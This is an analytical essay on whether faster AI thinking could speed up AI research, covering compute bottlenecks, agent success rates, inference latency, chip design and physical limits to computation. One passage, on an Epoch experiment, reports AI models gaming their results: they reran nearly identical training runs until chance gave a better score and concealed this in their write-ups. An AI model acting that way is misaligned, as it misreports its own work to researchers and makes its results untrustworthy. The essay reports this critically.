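The hardest case for fast researchers is when they speed up but the stock of computers for experiments stays the same. Whether computing power would then cap progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If computing becomes 1% more expensive relative to researchers and companies respond by using 2% less computing per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If they use 0.5% less, it is 0.5. An elasticity of zero means the proportions are fixed, as with bicycles, which need two wheels per frame whatever wheels cost.

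A standard formula turns the elasticity σ into a prediction:

output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

L is the amount of thinking and C the amount of computing for experiments, both set to 1 at the start. The halves give the two inputs equal weight, which is a simplifying assumption. If thinking increases 1,000-fold and computing doesn't change, the results are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 1,000 times the thinking | Ceiling with unlimited thinking |
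|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | None |
| 2.58 | 330 | None |

Amdahl's law is the special case with an elasticity of 0.5, and the second row here matches the first row of the earlier table. An elasticity below 1 always implies a ceiling, but if the elasticity is just below 1, the ceiling is so high that it would hardly matter at first.

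Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from how the ratio of research computing to staff changed with their relative price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic version gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that thinking substitutes easily for computing. Their other version gave an elasticity of about zero. It assumed that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest current models, so each experiment becomes more expensive as models grow. In the table, the first result corresponds to a 330-fold gain and the second to no gain. With only four companies and ten years of data, the estimate depends almost entirely on whether small experiments are informative.

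In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Davidson (2025) thinks the elasticity is probably slightly below 1, roughly 0.8 to 1, so a shortage of computing would slow the later stages of an explosion more than the early ones. Economists have mostly found lower values for labour and capital in the wider economy, but Davidson doubts that those apply to AI research. Those estimates come from modest changes in the mix of inputs, whereas automation could multiply the amount of thinking many thousands of times. Better researchers could also choose more informative experiments and stop unpromising ones early. As algorithms improve, an experiment at a given level of ability also needs less computing, so the same chips can run more of them. This last argument bears on Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic version, in which the bottleneck arises because each experiment needs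 more and more computing.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses a thought experiment to test intuitions about speed. It compares an ordinary AI company, which has 4,000 researchers, 10 million H100 chips and a year to work, with a slow company that has 800 researchers, 500 million chips and only one week. Both can do about the same amount of computing in total. Most people would expect the slow company to achieve far less, because its staff would barely have time to look at one set of results. If losing that much time does so much harm, gaining time should help a lot. The essay therefore adds an automated company with 200,000 excellent researchers, who get 50 years of subjective time but only 200,000 chips.

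The slow company does show that output depends on more than computing. The inference from it to the automated company is weaker, because it assumes that gains and losses are roughly symmetrical. In the formula above, they are symmetrical only if the elasticity is 1, so that 50 times less thinking cuts output by a factor of 7 and 50 times more raises it by the same factor. At an elasticity of 0.5, the loss would be 26-fold and the gain less than 2-fold. The slow company does badly at either elasticity, so the intuition that it would do badly can't be used to decide which elasticity is right.

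Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) is cautiously optimistic, finding that the bottlenecks don't clearly seem strong enough to stop AI from improving very quickly once AI research is fully automated. It also points out that hardly anyone has worked out how long particular physical technologies would take to develop with a large supply of AI workers, including workers who think 100 times faster than people. The speed argument needs that estimate for better chips.

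### What AI agents do in AI research now

AI companies have started to publish measurements of their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents (AI models that carry out multi-step programming work) completed real research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that some of the increase may come from researchers changing which tasks they gave the agents.

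Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. An agent that monitors a training run saves a person's time but doesn't shorten the run.

OpenAI's researchers gained more from running many agents than from any single fast one. Agent work per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day, and by mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some individual jobs also got quicker. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that testing an experimental tool now takes one day instead of several.

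OpenAI also asked employees in its research division what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If computing were the only bottleneck, extra thinking would add nothing, and no team should give up any computing power for agents. The answers therefore count against an elasticity of zero, at least for small changes. But the questions were hypothetical, and the answers concern today's mix of people, agents and chips, which is very far from one with 1,000 times as much thinking.

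OpenAI expects something like Amdahl's law to apply. Tasks that are hard to automate could hold back progress as they make up a larger share of the researchers' work, and computing could matter more as other bottlenecks ease, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), which covers an earlier OpenAI report from September.

The effect on overall progress is harder to see. iXBT reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of an index of AI ability, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. That is only 17% faster, though the figures cover different models and periods, and most of the growth in agent use came near the end. The evaluation group METR estimated a larger acceleration at Anthropic, whose internal index rose 1.9 times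 as fast after October 2025. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of this by October 2026, whereas the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that more spending and other inputs could explain much of it, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

None of these figures separates speed from ability. The success rates mostly measure ability, since running an agent faster doesn't help it complete a task it can't do. Speed would help if the agent could use the time saved to try again. With a 46% chance on each attempt, five independent attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time. But attempts by the same model aren't independent, because a model that lacks some piece of knowledge will lack it every time. Somebody also has to recognise which attempt worked, and in research that can be most of the work.

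An experiment by Epoch AI shows how this can go wrong. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) test whether AI models can make a discovery comparable to one by human researchers. They chose a recent paper on a training technique called SDPO, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had to invent a new technique that beat a strong existing method. The models had no internet access, and each could use 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, or about four months of continuous work on one GPU.

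Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. On a generous assessment, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the gain from SDPO, but it also made training much slower, so with equal training time it achieved only 15%. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance alone would eventually produce a better-looking score, and they disclosed little or nothing about this in their write-ups. Anyone relying on such results would have to check each one, and if people do the checking, faster AI won't speed up that part of the work.

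The experiment provides little evidence about what more computing would have achieved, because Owen and Bye didn't vary the budget. It does suggest that the models lacked more than ideas, since newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper still failed to match it. One, Fable 5.1, tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several unsuccessful experiments. Running these models 1,000 times faster would have produced the same results sooner, unless they could have used the extra time to find and correct their mistakes.

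Extra speed should help most where a computer can check the results, because a fast agent can then try many approaches and keep whatever works. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents have recently made progress on such research tasks. But these tasks are narrow, and the article's two case studies suggest that agents can't yet do more open-ended research.

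## What sets the speed at which today's AI models think?

How quickly an AI agent can work through a series of attempts depends largely on how fast its model writes, because language models reason by writing out their thoughts. At 50 tokens a second, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take over three minutes. At 750 tokens a second, which OpenAI reached with one of its leading models in August 2026, they take about 13 seconds.

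### One token after another

A language model takes all the text so far as input and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model can't start on the fifth token until the fourth exists, because the fourth is part of its input.

The work on a single token is also sequential. A large model has about 100 layers, and each layer works on the output of the previous one. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, counts four matrix multiplications in a standard layer that must run one after another. A 100-layer model therefore performs 400 dependent multiplications for each token, and four million for the 10,000-token train of thought. But the chip can process the tokens in a user's prompt side by side, because they all exist from the start.

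A GPU usually has to reread the weights for every token because they don't fit on the chip. The H100 has 50 megabytes of on-chip cache, while a single layer of a typical model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up about 1.75 gigabytes.

Many large models reduce this reading with a design called a mixture of experts. Most of each layer consists of alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The weights a token uses are called its active weights.

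For a model on one chip, Erdil's formula is:

time per token = the larger of W/B and 2 × N × b/C

W is the size of the active weights in bytes, B is the memory bandwidth, N is the number of active weights, b is the number of users the chip serves together, and C is the chip's FLOP/s. The first term is the time for reading the weights, and the second is the time for arithmetic. Suppose the active weights take up 100 gigabytes and the bandwidth is 8 terabytes per second. Reading the weights takes 12.5 milliseconds, so the model writes 80 tokens a second.

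Extra users cost no time until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. For 16-bit weights on an H100, that happens at about 300 users. (In a mixture of experts, different users need different experts, so more users also mean more reading.)

### Spreading a model over many chips

Several chips can split the weights and read their parts at the same time. With 64 chips, the reading time in the example above falls from 12.5 milliseconds to 0.2, which by itself would allow about 5,000 tokens a second. Large models often have to be split anyway because they don't fit on one chip. In an example from *MLSYS·IM* (Reddi, 2026), the open model Llama 3 70B needs about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and an H100 holds only 80.

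But each chip now has only part of every result. Before the next multiplication can start, the chips have to exchange their partial results and add them up. If each of 100 layers needs two exchanges of 5 microseconds, the exchanges add 1 millisecond per token, and the rate is only about 830 tokens a second. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of chips:

| Chips | Reading weights | Exchanges | Tokens per second | Total chip time per token |
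|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 ms | None | 80 | 12.5 ms |
| 8 | 1.6 ms | 1 ms | 390 | 21 ms |
| 64 | 0.2 ms | 1 ms | 830 | 77 ms |
| 512 | 0.02 ms | 1 ms | 980 | 520 ms |

Increasing the number of chips from 64 to 512 speeds up token generation by less than a fifth and makes each token almost seven times as expensive. Speed would not exceed 1,000 tokens a second however many chips were used.

The speed of light has very little to do with this. Light in glass fibre takes about 5 nanoseconds per metre, so it could travel a kilometre in 5 microseconds, and the 64 chips might be 2 metres apart. If each exchange took only the 20 nanoseconds light needs to go there and back, all 200 exchanges would take 4 microseconds per token, and the 64 chips would write about 5,000 tokens a second.

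Nearly all of the 5 microseconds is spent starting the exchange on every chip, passing the data through switches and waiting for the slowest chip. Erdil took typical delays from the code of NVIDIA's communication software. Starting an exchange takes 6.8 microseconds, each further GPU in the same server adds 1.2, and each doubling of the number of servers adds 10. By these figures, 5 microseconds is optimistic for H100s.

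Since exchanges get slower as more chips take part, adding chips eventually slows a model down. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, Llama 3 70B runs fastest on 26 H100s, at 234 tokens a second. A model with the reported design of GPT-4 would need 173 of them and reach only 56. For large models at their best number of chips, the time per token is roughly proportional to

(total delay between chips)^(2/3) × (time to read the weights on one chip)^(1/3)

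Halving the delay between chips cuts the time per token by 37%, while doubling the memory bandwidth cuts it by 21%. On a single GPU, memory bandwidth accounts for nearly all of the time per token because there is no communication between chips.

Serial speed has improved slowly as a result. In Erdil's fuller model, the maximum speed for Llama 3 70B rises from 105 tokens a second on NVIDIA's V100 (2017) to 152 on the H100 (2022), a gain of 45% in five years. Larger models can easily cancel that gain, because the time per token grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights. Google researchers measured 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for versions of PaLM with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights, which fits the rule closely.

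### Keeping the weights on the chip

The fastest chips of 2026 avoid most of the time spent reading a model's weights by storing them in SRAM, the fast memory on the processor itself. SRAM takes up much more silicon per gigabyte than DRAM, so the designer needs either a very large chip or a great many small ones.

Cerebras makes a single chip out of an entire silicon wafer. Its newest wafer holds 44 gigabytes and has a memory bandwidth of 43.2 petabytes per second, according to Cerebras (2026). At that rate it could read all its memory in about a microsecond, while an H100 needs 24 milliseconds to read its 80 gigabytes. A model too large for one wafer occupies several, each holding a group of layers, and a token passes from one wafer to the next. The wafers communicate once per group of layers instead of several times per layer. Cerebras has cut the delay between wafers from 5 microseconds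 to as little as 2.

Groq used many small chips instead. NVIDIA bought its assets for $20 billion in December 2025 and now sells the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips, each with about 500 megabytes of SRAM. The compiler (the software that translates a model into instructions) sets in advance what every chip does in each clock cycle, which removes much of the waiting. *Hot Chips 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives the delay from one chip to the next as 350 nanoseconds.

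More memory bandwidth alone would have raised speed less than proportionally. Groq's earlier chips had up to 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100, but in 2024 they were generally only two to three times as fast as the best service on NVIDIA's GPUs. This is about what Erdil's formula predicts, because speed in the formula grows with the cube root of bandwidth, and the cube root of 24 is 2.9.

The start-up Taalas builds the weights of a single model into the circuit, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from memory. But each new model needs a new chip, which is a serious drawback when developers replace their best models every few months.

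OpenAI runs its Ultrafast service for GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras wafers. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives a top speed of 750 tokens a second, 14 times the standard speed. The newer GPT-6 Astra reaches only 300 tokens a second (IT之家, *最高每秒 300 个词元：OpenAI 推出 GPT‑6 Astra Ultrafast 服务*, 2026), perhaps because it is a larger model. Small models, such as GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, run much faster. AI Central's *Cerebras* describes this lightweight coding model as OpenAI's first product on non-NVIDIA chips.

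| Hardware or service | Model | Tokens per second for one user | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Ultrafast | GPT-6 Astra | Up to 300 | IT之家 |
| OpenAI Ultrafast (Cerebras) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Up to 750 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI (Cerebras) | GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Over 1,000 | AI Central |
| NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4 31B | 3,431 | Tom's Hardware |
| Cerebras CS-4 | GPT-OSS-120B | Over 4,400 | Cerebras |

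The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured the 3,431 tokens a second with a 100,000-token context, and NVIDIA showed 10,996 on the same model in a demonstration. The next-fastest public service reached 870. But the LPX was serving one request at a time, while the public services shared their hardware among many customers, so the fourfold gap between 3,431 and 870 overstates the difference between the chips.

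At 4,400 tokens a second, each token takes about 230 microseconds. The wafer can read all its memory in one microsecond, so reading weights is probably no longer the main delay. Further gains have to come from shortening the chain of calculations and exchanges.

Generating tokens faster also doesn't speed up everything an agent does. In Cerebras's tests on GDP-Val, a set of professional office tasks, Ultrafast finished 5.6 times faster than the standard service (Er 2026, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*). If it generated tokens 14 times faster, Amdahl's law implies that about 12% of the original time went to other work, such as running programs.

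### Drafting several tokens at once

Software can also reduce the number of times a large model must run in sequence. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Checking is faster than writing because the drafted tokens already exist, so the large model can process them in parallel and read its weights once for all of them. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one. The rule for accepting tokens keeps the text statistically identical to what the large model would have written alone.

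Suppose the large model accepts each drafted token with a probability of 80%, about the middle of the range Erdil found for the Llama models. With five drafted tokens, each pass yields (1 − 0.8⁵)/(1 − 0.8) = 3.4 tokens on average. If the small model takes a tenth as long per token as the large one, drafting and checking together take 1.5 times as long as generating one token the ordinary way, so text appears 2.2 times as fast.

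Longer drafts soon stop helping, because the chance that ten tokens in a row are all acceptable is only 11%. Even an infinitely long draft that took no time to write would yield only five tokens per pass. For Llama 3.1 405B on H100s, Erdil calculates that speculative decoding raises the most economical speed from 35 to 71 tokens a second and the cost per token by 12%.

### What the speed costs

A provider can nearly always make tokens cheaper by serving more users at once. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) describes an experiment in which going from 8 simultaneous requests to 48 cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.6. But the chips then have more data to exchange at every layer, and each user waits longer. Erdil's model searches possible numbers of chips and users to find the highest speed at each cost.

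OpenAI's prices in late 2026 roughly indicate the trade-off between speed and cost. A million output tokens from GPT-6 Astra cost $50 at standard speed, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and $300 on Ultrafast. The intermediate Fast mode costs twice the standard price. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it runs at up to 2.5 times the standard speed, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*. Prices also depend on what customers will pay, but here they rise roughly in line with speed.

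At 300 tokens a second, an Astra agent on Ultrafast writes a million tokens in 56 minutes. Ultrafast is up to eight times as fast as standard in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so a standard agent could need over seven hours. The million Ultrafast tokens cost $300, for which a developer could run six standard agents and get six million tokens. Ultrafast is therefore worth buying mainly when each step depends on the one before, or when somebody is waiting for the answer.

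Chips that rely on SRAM also limit the size of the model. A model with 31 billion 8-bit weights fills about 62 LPX chips, while one NVIDIA Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, enough for nine copies. A large mixture-of-experts model would need more than a thousand LPX chips. Cerebras writes that its wafers can support models with over 50 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, such a model would fill more than 1,100 wafers. If passing data from one wafer to the next takes 2 microseconds, those transfers alone would keep the model below about 440 tokens a second.

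Long texts also slow a model down, because it reads stored data about all the earlier tokens each time it writes a new one. For Mistral Large 2, an open model with 123 billion weights, Erdil calculates that a 100,000-token text means reading 36 gigabytes for each new token. This data is different for every user, so serving more users together doesn't reduce the amount read per user. Memory bandwidth therefore matters more for agents with long histories than for short chats.

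Many providers therefore combine the two kinds of hardware, using GPUs to process the prompt and SRAM chips to write the answer. *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes one such service, which aims for up to 3,000 tokens a second. NVIDIA also presents the LPX as a complement to its GPUs. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that a quarter of the data-centre capacity for coding applications would use Groq chips, according to *Nvidia begins production of Groq AI racks after $20B purchase* (Avcıoğlu, 2026).

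### How large can a training run get?

Training has a serial chain too. At each step, the model processes a batch of text, and the software compares its predictions with the real text and slightly adjusts the weights. All the tokens in a batch can go through the model in parallel, but the next step has to wait for the new weights. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but only up to a point, because the software uses each batch to estimate which way to adjust the weights, and once that estimate is good, more text hardly improves it.

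*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates how large a three-month training run could get. A bigger run in the same time needs more GPUs, so each GPU gets a smaller piece of every matrix multiplication. If the piece is a cube, the arithmetic grows with its volume and the data the GPU has to move grows with its surface. Halving the sides cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so GPUs with smaller pieces spend more time waiting for data. For H100s, this starts to seriously reduce efficiency at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Developers could still do larger runs by buying more GPUs, but they would get less computation from each one.

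Latency sets a second limit, which extra GPUs can't overcome. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified model has two matrix multiplications per layer on the way forward through the network and two on the way back. Each takes at least 9 microseconds, about half of it because a GPU needs around 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest multiplication, and the rest because of the network. The limit then follows in a few steps:

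- With 100 layers, a training step takes at least 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds.
- Three months have room for about 2.2 billion such steps.
- At 4 million tokens per batch, the model sees about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
- By a common rule of 20 training tokens per weight, this is enough for a model with about 430 trillion weights.
- At 6 FLOPs per weight and token, the total is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

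More steps allow both more tokens and a larger model, so the limit grows with the square of the number of steps. Cutting latency tenfold would raise the limit a hundredfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold cut is about the most engineers could achieve without a major change in technology, since the delay between chips would then be only a few times that of an ordinary memory access.

The assumption about batch size matters even more. If useful batches grow with the size of the run as fast as the AI company DeepSeek has reported, both limits rise more than 100,000-fold. The estimates are therefore much less certain than the word "wall" suggests.

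Leading AI companies rarely publish how much computation they use for training, so figures for 2026 have to be estimated from the trend. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that the largest training run of 2024 used about 10²⁶ FLOP and that the computation used in such runs grows 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, the largest runs of 2026 would use roughly 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about a tenth of the first limit and a ten-thousandth of the second. If the trend continued, developers would reach the first limit in 2028 and the second in about 2033.

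Newer hardware has probably raised the first limit. NVIDIA's current racks connect 72 GPUs through the company's fastest links, compared with 8 in the H100 servers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that if those links could connect every GPU in a cluster, training would stay efficient up to about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Cost may limit training before latency does, because at 2024 rental prices a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars.

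These estimates cover training on existing text. Developers also train reasoning models and agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model slowly writes its own attempts, token by token, before software scores them and adjusts the weights. An attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 33 minutes at 50 tokens a second. If each update waits for one such attempt, 1,000 updates in a row would take 23 days, or a day and a half at 750 tokens a second. Developers can save some of this time by starting new attempts before the previous update has finished, but the model then learns partly from attempts by an older version of itself.

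## What is the fastest and most efficient computer that physics allows?

Delays between chips slow training and text generation today, but engineers can still reduce them. By contrast, physical laws set a minimum for the heat a computer gives off when it erases information, and they limit how quickly anything can change, how much information fits into a space and how fast signals travel. These laws leave enormous room to increase throughput but much less to increase serial speed.

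### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit releases at least this much heat:

k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. Some papers give 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the ln 2.

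In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd explains why erasing a bit can produce heat. The basic laws of physics never turn two different states of the world into the same state. Erasing resets a bit to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so the information about its earlier value must go somewhere else. The computer may simply move it to another bit, but if it goes into the random motion of molecules, it makes that motion more disordered. Adding one bit of disorder at temperature T means adding kT ln 2 of heat.

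Landauer's result applies only to operations that lose information, whereas the mathematician John von Neumann had earlier speculated that every logical operation must use at least this much energy. NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, has no minimum energy use because its input can be worked out from its output.

Igor Markov's *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* cites a 2012 experiment as confirming the principle. Physicists in Lyon used a laser to hold a microscopic glass bead, suspended in water, in one of two neighbouring traps representing 0 and 1. They erased this bit by lowering the barrier between the traps and pushing the bead into the same trap wherever it had started. Fast erasures gave off more heat than the limit. As the team slowed them down, the average heat fell towards kT ln 2 and levelled off there.

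The H100 uses 0.7 trillionths of a joule per FLOP, enough energy to erase about 250 million bits at this limit. But ordinary circuits overwrite many bits during a single FLOP, so the H100 uses less than 250 million times the minimum energy for the bits it erases.

Cooling a computer lowers the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but the cooling itself takes energy. At 4 kelvin, the minimum is 75 times lower than at 300 kelvin. However, even a perfect refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to room temperature, so the total energy needed is no lower. Real refrigerators need much more. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that flips using an estimated five times the physical minimum energy. It works at −269 °C, and the energy used for cooling cancels much of its claimed million-fold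 advantage over today's chips.

### How fast can anything change?

The Margolus–Levitin theorem of 1998 limits how quickly a physical system can move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it:

shortest time = h / (4 × E)

A physical system can change state at most 4E/h times per second, where E is its average energy above its lowest possible energy and h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. One joule therefore allows at most 6 × 10³³ changes per second. This limit exists because a changing quantum state combines several states of different energy, each oscillating at a frequency proportional to its energy. The overall state changes as these oscillations move out of step, which happens slowly at low energies.

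This energy has to be present, but the computer doesn't have to use it up. In principle, it can reuse the same joule for the next operation.

Lloyd points out that the limit on total operations is the same for serial and parallel machines. If a designer divides the energy among a million gates, each gate runs a million times slower than a single gate with all the energy would. At this limit, the designer could therefore trade throughput for serial speed one for one, which is impossible with today's chips.

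However, the theorem may not strictly limit computing speed. The physicist Stephen Jordan argued in 2017 that a suitably designed quantum system could compute faster than its energy seems to allow. On this view, a firm speed limit also depends on assumptions about how densely information can be packed and how fast it can travel.

Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit in the 1960s, based on the energy contained in mass. His limit is mc²/h, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram of computer. Lloyd notes that critics said the derivation misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time. The objection hardly changes the result, because the Margolus–Levitin theorem gives a figure only four times as high.

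Nobody can use all the energy in a kilogram of matter. The electrons that hold atoms together have energies of around one electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), which lets them change state about 10¹⁵ times per second. The fastest processors run at 5 to 6 GHz, and each cycle contains a dozen or more gate delays, so a single gate is about 10,000 times slower than this limit. That leaves room for speed to double roughly 13 times. If everything else in the computer sped up by the same factor, an AI could do a year's thinking in about an hour.

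### Distance and memory

Everything else probably couldn't keep pace, because signals can't travel faster than light. At 1.83 GHz, light covers 16 centimetres in one clock cycle, so two parts of a machine that must exchange a request and an answer within a cycle can be at most 8 centimetres apart. At 10¹⁵ steps per second, light covers only 0.3 micrometres per step, so a machine that stayed synchronised at that rate would have to be smaller than most bacteria.

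Light also takes 33 picoseconds to cross a chip one centimetre wide, which is a tenth of a cycle at 3 GHz. Signals in today's wires take more than a full cycle to cross it. Steps that need data from the far side of such a chip can therefore speed up by only somewhat more than tenfold, however fast the gates become. A smaller machine could speed them up further, but it would have to fit the same memory into less space.

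Larger machines can still split up the work, within a limit that David Fisher derived in 1988. In t steps, signals can arrive from at most about t processors away in each direction. In three dimensions, about t³ processors can therefore contribute to the answer, each doing at most t steps of work, for a total of about t⁴. A job of a trillion steps therefore takes at least about 1,000 steps in three dimensions, or 10,000 on a flat chip, even with unlimited processors. Markov considers this one of the few reasonably tight limits on computers.

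The Bekenstein bound limits how much information can fit into a sphere of radius R that contains energy E:

bits ≤ 2π × R × E / (ħ × c × ln 2)

Here ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. Jacob Bekenstein derived the bound from black holes, which become more disordered as matter falls in. If something held more information than the bound allows, dropping it into a black hole could remove more disorder from the outside world than the hole gained, which would break the second law of thermodynamics. For one kilogram in a litre, the bound is about 10⁴² bits, but ordinary thermodynamics sets a much lower limit.

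### The ultimate laptop

Lloyd applied these limits to an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By Einstein's E = mc², its mass contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. If all of this energy took part in the computation, this "ultimate laptop" could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Lloyd estimated its memory by treating the energy as light filling the litre and counting the states this light could be in, which gave 2.1 × 10³¹ bits.

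To reach these figures, the laptop would have to turn all its matter into radiation at about 600 million kelvin. Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. No material could contain the radiation, and nobody knows how to control it well enough to compute with it.

It would also overheat. Correcting an error erases information, which produces heat that the laptop has to shed through its surface. It could radiate this heat fast enough only if no more than about one in 10 billion operations caused an error. At that error rate, it would give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun, and would need to replace its entire energy content in less than a nanosecond.

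Light takes about a third of a nanosecond to cross the laptop, and each bit could flip several billion times in that period, so the laptop is a highly parallel machine. Compressing it would shorten the distances signals travel and make it more serial, until it became a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres. A signal could then travel around the black hole in about the time it takes to flip a bit. The black hole would evaporate after about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, and physicists don't know whether anyone could program one or read its output.

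Lloyd also considered a less extreme computer made of ordinary matter, which stores one bit on each atomic nucleus:

| One-kilogram computer | Memory (bits) | Operations per second | Flips per bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laptop in 2000 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 1 |
| Ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus | 10²⁵ | 10⁴⁰ | 10¹⁵ |
| Ultimate laptop | 2 × 10³¹ | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 10¹⁹ |
| Black hole | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 10³⁴ |

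Even the ordinary-matter version would have serious problems with reading data and with heat. Reading just 10²³ bits one after another, at a trillion bits per second, would take over 3,000 years. The computer could also run at full speed only if it erased almost no bits. If each of its 10⁴⁰ operations per second erased a bit at room temperature, the Landauer heat would be 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than 150 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

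### Limits that matter sooner

Lloyd estimated that Moore's law would have to continue for 250 years to get from the laptops of 2000 to the ultimate laptop. In 2014, the consensus in the semiconductor industry was that it would last another 10 to 20 years. Markov argues that limits like Lloyd's are too loose to affect practical computers, because computers run into other obstacles much earlier.

Wires are one such obstacle, because designers can make them fast or pack them densely, but not both. Thin wires have high resistance, while thick ones have more capacitance with their neighbours. Until about 2000, gates caused most of the delay in a chip. Wires now cause most of it, and they get slower relative to gates with each new generation. By 2014, between 50% and 80% of the gates in high-performance chips were repeaters, which strengthen signals along the wires but do no logic.

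Heat and leakage limit how far CMOS chips can improve, and heat forces designers to leave parts of a chip switched off. Manufacturing also imposes limits. By 2014, the insulating layer in a transistor was only a few atoms thick, so a few missing atoms could change how the transistor behaved. Design is difficult too, because arranging billions of transistors involves optimisation problems that only approximate methods can solve fast enough. One better method cut the power use of some Intel chips by 30%, which suggests that the earlier designs were far from optimal.

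Engineers have found ways around some practical limits. According to the standard formula for how sharply a lens can focus, lasers with a wavelength of 193 nanometres shouldn't have been able to print features much smaller than 70 nanometres. Manufacturers distorted the pattern on the mask to compensate for the blur, and used the same lasers down to the 14-nanometre generation. Forecasts have also been too optimistic. The industry once expected 10 GHz processors from its 45-nanometre technology but got 3 to 4 GHz.

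Markov is right that a chip designer can ignore Lloyd's figures. They are more useful for judging whether physics will soon stop computers from improving, and for throughput it clearly will not. The time light takes to cross a chip is already a much closer limit on serial speed.

### Computing without erasing

Because Landauer's limit applies only to erased bits, a computer that erased nothing could in principle use less energy. But most logic gates lose information. If an AND gate outputs 0, for example, its inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0.

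The Toffoli gate has three inputs and three outputs. It leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third if both are 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits, so no information is lost. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two inputs, and designers can build any other logic from Toffoli gates.

A reversible computer would soon fill up with leftover bits, and erasing them would release the heat it is designed to avoid. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, solved this problem. The computer runs the calculation, copies the answer, and then runs the steps backwards, which returns all the leftover bits to their starting values. This roughly doubles the number of steps and takes extra memory.

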